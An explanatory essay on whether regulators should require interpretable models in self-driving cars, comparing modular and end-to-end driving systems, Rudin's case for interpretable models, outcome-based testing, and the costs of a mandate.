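# Should self-driving cars be required to use interpretable models? What transparency regulators and the public need

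## How a self-driving car decides, and what it means to explain or test it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can do the whole driving task, at least in some places and some weather, without a person watching the road. Engineers and lawyers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. Self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), listed Austin, Houston and Dallas as the cities where the company runs robotaxis without a human supervisor.

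Self-driving cars rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that engineers tune by training on examples. A person can read every one of those numbers and still not know why the car braked. Lawmakers therefore have to choose what to require of developers: models that people can understand, proof of safe results regardless of how the model works, or a safety argument and evidence open to outside audit. Choosing among these takes some knowledge of what people can read inside a driving system, which varies considerably between designs.

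### Who watches the road, and who approves the car

An ADS differs from a driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human driver must keep watching and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is driver assistance despite its name. Tesla (2025) states in its annual report that the driver "is responsible for remaining fully engaged in the driving operation". On the industry's scale from Level 0 to Level 5, FSD (Supervised) is at Level 2, and an ADS begins at Level 3.

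Supervised and driverless cars can run much the same software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's robotaxis as using the FSD architecture for all perception and planning. If FSD (Supervised) misses a pedestrian, the human driver is supposed to brake, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to do so. Crash figures for FSD (Supervised) therefore reflect the machine and the driver together, and are weak evidence about the machine alone.

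Countries also differ in when regulators get to ask questions. The European Union uses type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that the vehicle meets federal standards and the authority checks afterwards. Elluswamy said that Tesla had to convince European regulators before it could ship its supervised software in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania. Regulators in that position can demand an explanation while they can still refuse approval. In the United States, the federal regulator tends to ask questions after something has gone wrong.

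### A pedestrian behind a van, in a modular system

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour past a van at the kerb, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. The car covers about 1.4 metres every tenth of a second.

In a modular system, the classical design, separate parts handle separate stages of the task and pass their results along. Nebot and Berrio Perez set out the stages, and each leaves something a person could read later:

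1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) record the street. Anyone can replay the video and find the first frame in which a foot shows past the van.
2. Localization. The system matches its measurements to a map. The log gives the car's position and lane.
3. Perception. Software detects and classifies objects and estimates where they are and how fast they move. An entry might read: pedestrian, 16 metres ahead, moving left at 1.5 metres a second. On an engineer's screen this shows up as a labelled box around the person.
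4. Prediction. The system forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. The log might hold two paths for the pedestrian, one that crosses the lane and one that stops at its edge, with a probability for each.
5. Planning. The system picks a path for the car, which the log stores as a series of positions and speeds.
6. Control. The path becomes steering, throttle and brake commands, each with a time stamp.

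If the car hits the pedestrian, an engineer can go through this list to find which stage failed. If no box appeared around the pedestrian until too late, perception failed. If the box appeared in time but the forecast had the pedestrian staying put, that points to prediction. If the forecast was right but the planned speed never dropped, the planner is at fault. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) calls this traceability the main advantage of the modular design, but also gives a drawback, which is that an error in an early stage carries forward and grows.

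In a modular system, people can read the result of each stage, but not always how the stage produced it. The perception stage, for example, is usually a neural network, so the log can show that the box around an object appeared late, but not why.

### The same pedestrian in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one neural network. Engineers train the whole network to turn sensor data into a driving path or into steering and acceleration, without writing rules about things like pedestrians and vans. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. In the first, the network learns to copy good human drivers. In the second, it practises rare and dangerous situations, many of them synthetic, and receives rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins.

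When the pedestrian steps out, a person can read the network's input (the video) and its output (a path that slows, or one that doesn't). The layers of numbers in between have no meanings assigned to them. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces a 2025 post in which Elluswamy illustrated the scale. Seven cameras record 36 frames a second at five million pixels a frame. Keeping 30 seconds of history and cutting the images into patches of five pixels by five gives about 1.5 billion patches. With maps, motion data and sound, Tesla rounds the total to 2 billion pieces of input, which the network must reduce to two numbers, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

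Elluswamy acknowledges that the network might learn a wrong cause, such as braking because tree branches are shaking. If the car in our example stops, it may have responded to the pedestrian or to the brake lights of the car in front, and the output alone doesn't show which.

Developers accept this because the readable boxes leave out information. A box records that a pedestrian is there but may omit that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Elluswamy's example is the difference between chickens that want to cross the road and geese that are just sitting in it. A programmer would struggle to define categories that separate the two, but a network that passes everything through to the final decision doesn't need them. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov makes a similar point about hand-picked variables in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than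 people think*: "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

### What the developers say they build

Most systems on the road now mix these two types. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and doesn't specify its architecture. Engineers can keep separate parts with readable outputs and still train them together by sending the error signal from the final decision back through every part.

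Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects. A slow one, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together), interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to forecast what other road users will do and propose a path. The readable outputs include objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, and a slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also lists "rationales" in text. AI Engineer (2025) describes a Waymo debugging display that marks the cars, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights the system has recognised. The components also exchange learned numerical codes that no person can read, so a correctly marked pedestrian doesn't prove that the car braked because of that readable output.

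A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that risks a collision. Waymo acknowledged in its 2026 post that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. So the part of the system that can describe things in words probably doesn't trigger the brakes when someone steps out from behind a van.

Tesla describes its driving system as a single network. The company dropped its hand-written driving rules in stages during 2024, starting with city streets. Fortune (2025) reported that the change reached motorways only at the end of September. This network also produces outputs that people can read. In a 2026 talk, Elluswamy listed vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and reasoning in plain language. His engineers use these outputs to trace a wrong action back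 to a mistake in how the network interpreted the scene. According to his 2025 post, a small version of the language-reasoning model already runs in version 14 of the FSD software.

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and models to carmakers, makes the most use of language. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a model that plans a path and also writes a reasoning trace, a short text about what matters in the scene and why the car should act. For the van, the trace might read: "Pedestrian emerging from behind parked van; brake to yield." The successor that NVIDIA released in 2026, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and can also draw boxes around the objects it refers to. NVIDIA presents it mainly as a development tool and a teacher, from which engineers derive smaller models that fit in a car. If the teacher were run on a recording of the crash, its trace would describe what the teacher would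 have done, but the small model in the car might have acted for some other reason. Even within a single system, the text may not match the reasons for the driving. *Hint-AD*, a 2024 research system, addressed this problem by tying the generated text to the driving system's intermediate outputs, a link that most earlier work lacked.

Wayve, a British developer, also promotes a single network, but Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system" and suggests that the companies may be exaggerating their differences. The companies have reason to exaggerate. Waymo's software chief told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that rivals' single end-to-end systems bring new risks, since "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Tesla's pitch is that modular systems have a low performance ceiling.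 These are all companies' accounts of their own products. They establish which readable outputs exist, but are much weaker evidence of how far the driving depends on those outputs.

### Four things that "transparency" can mean

People who ask for self-driving cars to be transparent may want any of four things, and a car can have any one of them without the other three.

They may want an interpretable model, one that a person can follow from input to output without a second model to explain it. A planner would qualify if it followed a written rule such as "brake if a pedestrian's forecast path crosses the car's path within three seconds." An interpretable planner can still be unsafe. If the programmer wrote the rule only for marked crossings, the car will follow it and hit the pedestrian by the van, even though anyone can read the rule.

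A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after the car has made a decision. For example, a heat map colours the parts of the camera image that most influenced the output, while a counterfactual test erases a pedestrian from the image and runs the network again to see whether the car still brakes. Both methods work on a network that no one understands or has tested, and a heat map can highlight the pedestrian even when the car brakes too late. Reasoning traces don't fit neatly into this category, because the driving model writes them itself along with the planned path. Experiments are needed to establish how far people can trust post-hoc explanations or reasoning traces.

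Outcome validation measures what the car does without examining how the system works inside. A developer can run the van scene thousands of times in simulation, varying the pedestrian's speed and the light, then repeat it on a track with a dummy and count the collisions. Elluswamy showed a small real example in which a Tesla passed too close to someone walking a dog at night and the human driver intervened. When engineers replayed the clip with newer software, the car went wider. Waymo points out that in a plain replay the surrounding traffic doesn't respond to what the car does, so a realistic test needs simulated road users who react. (Waymo's onboard "validation layer" is different from outcome validation, because it checks the path of one manoeuvre at a time while the car is driving.) A car could pass every such test without its makers knowing why it stops, and they could keep the results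 private.

Disclosure means that the developer shows outsiders its evidence, such as test results, known hazards, crash records and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A car can be bad even if its developer discloses everything. The developer might disclose, for example, that it never tested a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. Disclosure can also be partial. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo, which had relied on crash statistics to win trust, published a description of its architecture after its cars were involved in the deaths of pets. Such a description outlines how the system works but doesn't let outsiders check test results.

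Inconsistent vocabulary makes all this harder. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, treats a system as interpretable if people can assign meanings to its elements, and as explainable if it can express the important factors behind a result in terms people understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) uses the two words interchangeably. A law that requires only "transparency" or "explainability" therefore doesn't specify what a developer must build or hand over.

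### Who is asking

The right kind of transparency depends on the question, and different people have different questions about the same two seconds by the van.

| Who asks | The question | What could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Which part failed, and does the new version handle the same scene? | Intermediate outputs; replay in simulation |
| Approval authority | Will this type of vehicle handle such events safely enough to be on the road? | Test results and the safety argument behind them |
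| Crash investigator | When did the system detect the pedestrian, and what did it do next? | Time-stamped recordings from the car |
| Court | Did a defect or a careless decision cause the injury, and who is liable? | The crash record, plus evidence of what the developer knew |
| Passenger | Why did the car brake, and is it still working properly? | A short, timely message |
| Other road users | Has the car detected me, and will it stop? | Predictable driving or a visible signal |

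These people differ as much in how much time they have as in their expertise. The pedestrian needs an answer before taking another step, whereas a court can spend years on the recordings. They also differ in their access to data. The developer's engineers routinely have the intermediate data, while everyone else in the table depends on what the company volunteers or the law compels it to hand over.

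## The case for requiring interpretable models

Requiring models that people can follow is one way to make outsiders less dependent on developers. The best-known argument for doing so is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret. Her examples come from courts, hospitals, lending and power grids, so applying her argument to cars takes some extra work.

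### Rudin's premises

Rudin's first premise is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. A common method is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones. Driving researchers use this method too. The 2024 review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* describes a team that trained a set of decision trees to predict how well a camera-based object detector would perform in different surroundings.

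A simple model that imitates a complex one can also match its outputs while relying on different factors. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because it could instead rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

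Heat maps show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

Rudin's second premise is that opacity hides faults. One neural network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have made this obvious, but concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

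The remaining premise is that accuracy need not suffer. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences, and it predicts arrests about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the list gains another rule only when that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin also offers a reason to expect similar results elsewhere. When data is limited, many different models often fit about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory, and nobody knows whether it holds for driving.

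### Faults that good test scores can hide

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the classic example of a fault caught by inspection. In a hospital project in the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, scored 0.77.

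A less accurate system produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did contain this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide who needed a bed would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Test scores did not reveal this danger because the test patients had received the same kind of care.

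The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received prompt care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home too.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

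g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the probability of death, g is a fixed rescaling, and each x is a fact about the patient, such as age. Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at, for either one fact or a pair of them. The model scored 0.858, slightly above the less readable methods in the same comparison. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but here a doctor could delete or redraw the asthma graph. Other graphs had chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

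The asthma problem can also occur in driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive by copying humans, from video that includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, the network learns to brake when the light is on and ignores pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake.

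The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments in which they added the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but played worse. They cite the same pattern in another team's driving results from Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path matched the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, though with a wide spread.

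In both cases the fault appeared once the network was in control. A developer would miss it by testing only against recordings, but would probably notice it in simulation or on a track. This weakens causal confusion as an argument for readable models. Inspection helps most when the misleading cue is nearly always present, because even a long test drive might not expose the fault.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found a cue of this kind in a recent end-to-end research model. They split the model's internal numbers into 256 features and looked at which scenes activated each one. A feature that responds to a car close ahead also influenced the model's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. Such a model might do worse at lights when its car is first in the queue. When they switched off three features that seemed harmful, the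 model's overall benchmark score rose from 0.524 to 0.593, although the car made less progress along its route.

This is good evidence that inspecting the inside of a driving model finds faults, but it does little to support banning black-box models, because Motzkus and Bernhard inspected an ordinary end-to-end model after training. They also acknowledge that some features may have no clear meaning.

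Causal confusion remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning", according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), because each instance has so far needed its own fix or a resource-intensive general remedy. For example, a network that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Several fixes work during training and don't require anyone to interpret the model. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists some, including randomly hiding the car's past motion, and *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that counteracts misleading correlations. Adding language may not solve the problem. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether vision-language models drive better because they reason about causes or because language gives them new shortcuts.

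### From tables of data to camera images

An obvious objection to Rudin is that her best evidence comes from tabular data. The pneumonia data describe each patient with 46 named features, whereas a driving network works from camera images, in which a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin partly accepts this. She makes her claim about accuracy most strongly for data with "meaningful features", and she agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

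Rudin replies that image networks can be interpretable too. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which she co-wrote, describes one that identifies birds. The network learns ten prototypes for each species, each corresponding to a patch of a training photo, such as a sparrow's head. It scores how closely patches of a new photo resemble each prototype, adds up the weighted scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. In one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head scored 3.95 against a prototype for that species and 1.45 against one for Brewer's sparrow. The network computes its answer from these scores, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

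Across 200 species, the readable networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were built from, and in two of six comparisons they were more accurate. On photos of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 points. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), again including Rudin, extended the method to a newer type of image network in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. They name autonomous vehicles among the high-stakes uses that need interpretable models.

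But naming the bird in a photo is much easier than driving. A car has to follow many moving people at once and act within a fraction of a second. The prototype networks are also only partly interpretable. A person can see that the network matched one head to another, but ordinary neural network layers compute the resemblance, and nobody can follow how. Losing 3.5 points may be tolerable for identifying birds, but a regulator would want to know what a similar loss meant for pedestrians. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) reports encouraging results in simulation, linking greater interpretability to fewer infractions, but none of this work comes close to producing a car whose decisions people can follow from camera to brake.

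### Accountability, and people who never chose the risk

Rudin also points to incentives: a company that sells a risk score profits from it, while a prisoner suffers when the score is wrong. This argument doesn't carry over unchanged to driverless cars, because liability there shifts from the human driver to the manufacturer, as TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* points out. But liability gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent errors only if a court can establish what went wrong. Rudin warns that a legal right to an explanation may not help much, because it may not require the explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

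The pedestrian by the van, unlike a passenger, also never chose to take the risk of a driverless car. People in that position arguably have a stronger claim to know how the risk arises, or at least to have an authority find out for them. In Marquart's *Transparent and Interpretable AI* (2018), the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang observes that people crossing a road predict what a human driver will do, and asks how they should behave when an AI is driving. His point supports predictable driving more than interpretable models, because a pedestrian can't inspect a planner while stepping off the kerb, and a car with an uninterpretable planner could still behave predictably.

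### What a mandate could say

Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stronger would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make organisations that introduce black-box models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither specifies which parts of a car's driving system should be interpretable, and a driving law could set that requirement at three levels of strictness.

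The mildest rule would require readable intermediate outputs: "The system must record the road users it detects, their forecast paths and its own planned path, in a form the authority can read." An inspector could compare these records with the video. Waymo and Tesla both say they already produce such outputs, so compliance should be fairly cheap.

A self-driving car may not use its perception outputs to plan its path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, fed blank camera images to a research model called VAD. Its perception outputs failed completely, but its planned path barely changed, because the model relied mainly on the car's own motion. When the researchers set the speed input to 100 metres a second, the model planned wildly impractical paths. The dataset was partly responsible, because nearly 74% of it was driving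 straight ahead.

A useful rule would therefore also require the planned path to depend on the recorded objects. The authority could test this by deleting a pedestrian from the intermediate data and checking whether the car still brakes. But a developer could be sure of passing only if the planner had no other route to that information. This restriction would remove much of what developers like about end-to-end models, which can use details that the readable boxes leave out.

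A stricter law would require a readable planner: "The system must choose its path by written rules or a published formula, using inputs that people can read." An inspector could check compliance by running the recorded inputs through the rules and seeing whether they produce the same path. But people could read a planner with thousands of rules only one line at a time, and Rudin cites research that people can handle only about seven items at once. A formula can also hide a black box. The model that Motzkus and Bernhard examined gives each path separate scores for things like collisions and traffic lights. Anyone can read those scores, but a neural network produces them, including the traffic-light score that depended on the car ahead. The law would have to specify whether learned scores are allowed.

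The TechRadar article proposes the milder step of adding a layer of written rules that checks a neural network's manoeuvres before the car carries them out. Waymo's onboard validation layer already does a similar job. An authority could test such a layer by feeding it illegal manoeuvres. The rules would explain why the car rejected a path, but not why the network proposed the path the car took.

The strictest version of the law would require every model in the system, from camera to brake, to be one that a person can follow. Rudin says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, so an inspector would have no standard to apply until someone wrote one for driving. Waymo, Tesla, NVIDIA and Wayve all build on neural networks, so the law, read literally, would ban their systems. A narrower law could ban uninterpretable systems only where an equally good interpretable one exists, but judging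 by the published image work, it would probably ban nothing. Rudin's reporting requirement is more practical here, since an authority could check the reported tests. However, a developer would have little reason to make the interpretable version good, although Rudin expects that a careless attempt would attract criticism.

Of these, readable outputs with a test of dependence seem the most enforceable, and a wholly interpretable system the least.

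### Who argues for it in driving

People who make this case for cars today tend to ask for less than Rudin does. Atakishiyev (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that driving systems "must justify their actions", but develops ways to explain those actions and doesn't insist on interpretable models. The TechRadar author wants decisions that people can trace back to rules, and cites reports of a self-driving car entering a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden, London. With written rules, an engineer could check whether any rule covered police tape, though the car's neural networks would still have to recognise the tape.

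That author is a computer science professor at Oxford who also co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, a company that works on the kind of rule-based reasoning the article promotes. The company could gain customers from such a requirement, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Motzkus works for AUMOVIO, a car-industry supplier. Developers have the opposite interest because, as Rudin notes, companies see opacity as essential to protecting their intellectual property. A mandate would also affect competitors unequally. Waymo could probably meet a requirement for a rule-checking layer with its existing system, while Tesla, which uses a single network, might have to add one.

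## The case for judging cars by their results

A regulator could avoid the trouble of defining a readable model by testing only how the car drives. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Regulators want self-driving cars to kill and injure as few people as possible.
2. By that measure, a car with a readable model is worse than one with an unreadable model if it crashes more.
3. People already take drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and share the road with human drivers whose brains nobody can inspect.
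4. Regulators should therefore set a standard for driving, check whether cars meet it, and let developers choose the model.

Step 2 matters only if readable models drive worse, which Rudin doubts. Even if she is right, a developer with a readable model that drives well would pass the driving test anyway. A separate mandate would therefore make people safer only if reading the model reveals dangers that the test misses, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

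### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has dismissed the need for explainable AI, according to Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*, which sides with him but acknowledges that other experts don't. One reason to agree with him is that people are poor at explaining themselves. In WNYC Studios' interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he describes a writer choosing the next word of a sentence. The writer has no idea why that word came to mind, and any explanation made up afterwards has "some element of truth but definitely not the whole story".

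Hinton was talking about writing, but the same is probably true of driving. Someone who brakes for the pedestrian by the van may sincerely say they braked because they saw a foot, when they were already reacting to the brake lights of the car in front. Licensing authorities judge drivers by watching them drive and don't ask them for a true account of their thinking.

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued against the need for interpretability in NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), held at the large machine-learning conference then called NIPS. By one viewer's account of the recording, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end, noting that people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, brought up the asthma patients and argued that some faults in testing show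 up only if people can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

The organisers leaned towards Caruana. In their description of the symposium, NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they wrote that black-box models "will not suffice" for safe self-driving cars, because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes. LeCun made a broader argument in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, part of a separate dispute at the same conference. He argued that engineers have almost always built things that work before anyone had the theory to explain them.

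A mandate might also require the impossible. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses information theory to argue that nobody can comply with a rule requiring "full explainability" unless the rule specifies how much error is acceptable. Any explanation of a complex model that is simple enough for people to follow leaves something out. This is an argument against sweeping laws, but not against a rule that only required a record of detected pedestrians.

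### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex London developed the medical comparison most fully in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. London argues that in medicine, careful trials are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results.

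Some of those theories did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because more people taking beta-carotene were getting lung cancer than in the comparison group.

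I think these cases are more useful than the aspirin example for thinking about cars, because they show that an explanation people can follow may still be wrong. A readable braking rule can be wrong too, like the one that covered only marked crossings. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless another benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

London also has an answer to the asthma example. The prediction was right for patients who got the usual care, and a hospital would go wrong only by using it to decide who could go without that care. The remedy is to test a model on the exact decision it will make. For a car, that means testing how the network drives, not how well it predicts what human drivers do. This answer is good but incomplete, because somebody has to notice that what the model predicts differs from the decision it will be used for. In the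 pneumonia project, a readable rule alerted the researchers to that difference.

London would require developers of a black-box system to look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down, compare it with existing practice in trials, and keep auditing it after release. Regulators would allow each system only for the tasks on which it had passed testing, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. For a car, the equivalent limit is the operational design domain, so a system that had passed only on dry city streets couldn't carry passengers in snow.

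In *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test*, Saripalli, an engineer who develops autonomous shuttles, applies the same idea to cars. Saripalli proposes testing human drivers and the driving software on the same scenarios over many trials, and certifying any car that does at least as well as the people. The scenarios would include wrong-way vehicles, construction zones, and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. Software updates would face the same tests.

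That last detail points to a weakness in the comparison, since aspirin is always the same molecule but a developer can change a car's software overnight. Test results may also transfer less well for cars than for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* pairs London's argument with the rebuttal that a medical model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city, whereas drug effects often carry over from trials to ordinary practice. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, warns that black boxes "fail silently" when they meet a new population. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) goes further and argues that an opaque model's scores on safety tests don't indicate how it will perform after release.

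I think that last claim is too strong for driving. A regulator can require new tests in each new city, and developers, unlike drug companies, can rerun a dangerous scene thousands of times in simulation without hurting anyone. But the underlying problem remains, because testers can only include scenes they have thought of.

London's reasoning also limits the comparison, because it applies where people know little about causes. Structural engineers know a great deal about why bridges stand, and London accepts that people can reasonably expect them to explain their designs. Driving involves both well-understood and poorly understood causes. Physics can be used to calculate stopping distance, but nobody has an equation for whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. This suggests asking developers to explain the emergency braking calculation, and to justify the network that forecasts pedestrians'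 movements by its results.

Results also can't give people everything they may want. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the drug comparison for medical outcomes, but points out that medicine also involves relationships between people, and that opaque models leave patients without answers about their treatment. A family whose child was killed by a robotaxi will want to know why, which a low crash rate can't explain.

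### What a mandate could cost in injuries

The costs are easier to see with numbers. The rates here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose that self-driving cars could replace 1 billion miles of human driving a year, and that:

- human drivers injure 1.0 person per million miles;
- a self-driving car with an unreadable model injures 0.40;
- a car with a readable model injures 0.44, which is 10% worse.

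| What the law does | Injuries in year 1 | Injuries in years 2 to 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allows the unreadable model immediately | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Requires the readable model, which is ready immediately | 440 | 3,960 | 4,400 |
| Requires the readable model, which takes a year to build | 1,000 | 3,960 | 4,960 |

In the last case, people do all the driving in the first year, and the mandate costs 960 injuries over the decade. In general, the extra injuries are

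M × [D × (h − a) + T × (r − a)],

where M is millions of miles a year, D is the years of delay, T is the years of driving after that, and h, a and r are the injury rates for humans, the unreadable model and the readable one. With these rates, the single year of delay costs 600 injuries and nine years of slightly worse driving cost 360. So a mandate that barely affects safety could still be expensive if it takes developers long to comply.

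The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the unreadable car really injures 1.2 people per million miles, keeping it off the road for a year prevents 200 injuries. The example also assumes that every self-driven mile replaces a human-driven one. If half the miles are new trips, a year's delay adds only 100 injuries, because people driving the other half would cause 500 and self-driving cars covering all the miles would cause 400.

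The table also omits the injuries the mandate is meant to prevent by letting people read the model and find faults that testing misses. If reading the model does reveal such faults, the mandate has a net benefit once it prevents more than 960 injuries over the ten years. A 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise injure 9,600 people would roughly meet that threshold. But a fault that large would more than triple the expected injuries, so it would probably show up early in crash figures. The mandate's benefit would therefore have to come mainly from finding smaller faults that would otherwise stay hidden for years.

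This argument depends on knowing the injury rates, and people who disagree about a mandate often disagree about the rates too. A separate problem is how many miles of driving it takes to establish them.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Even if everyone agreed on the rates, many people might reject a car that crashes less often than they do, simply because it sometimes crashes. Hinton himself raised this possibility in a later interview, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*.

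Some philosophers see a similar double standard in demands for transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates their case as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

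The first premise looks fairly safe for driving. A self-driving car can keep a time-stamped record of what it detected and where it planned to go, while a human driver relies on memory. The second premise is more doubtful. The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. For example, they think that when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, people need an explanation of its design to understand the faulty behaviour. Unlike a car, a person also has a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive questions, which the two philosophers mention but don't develop.

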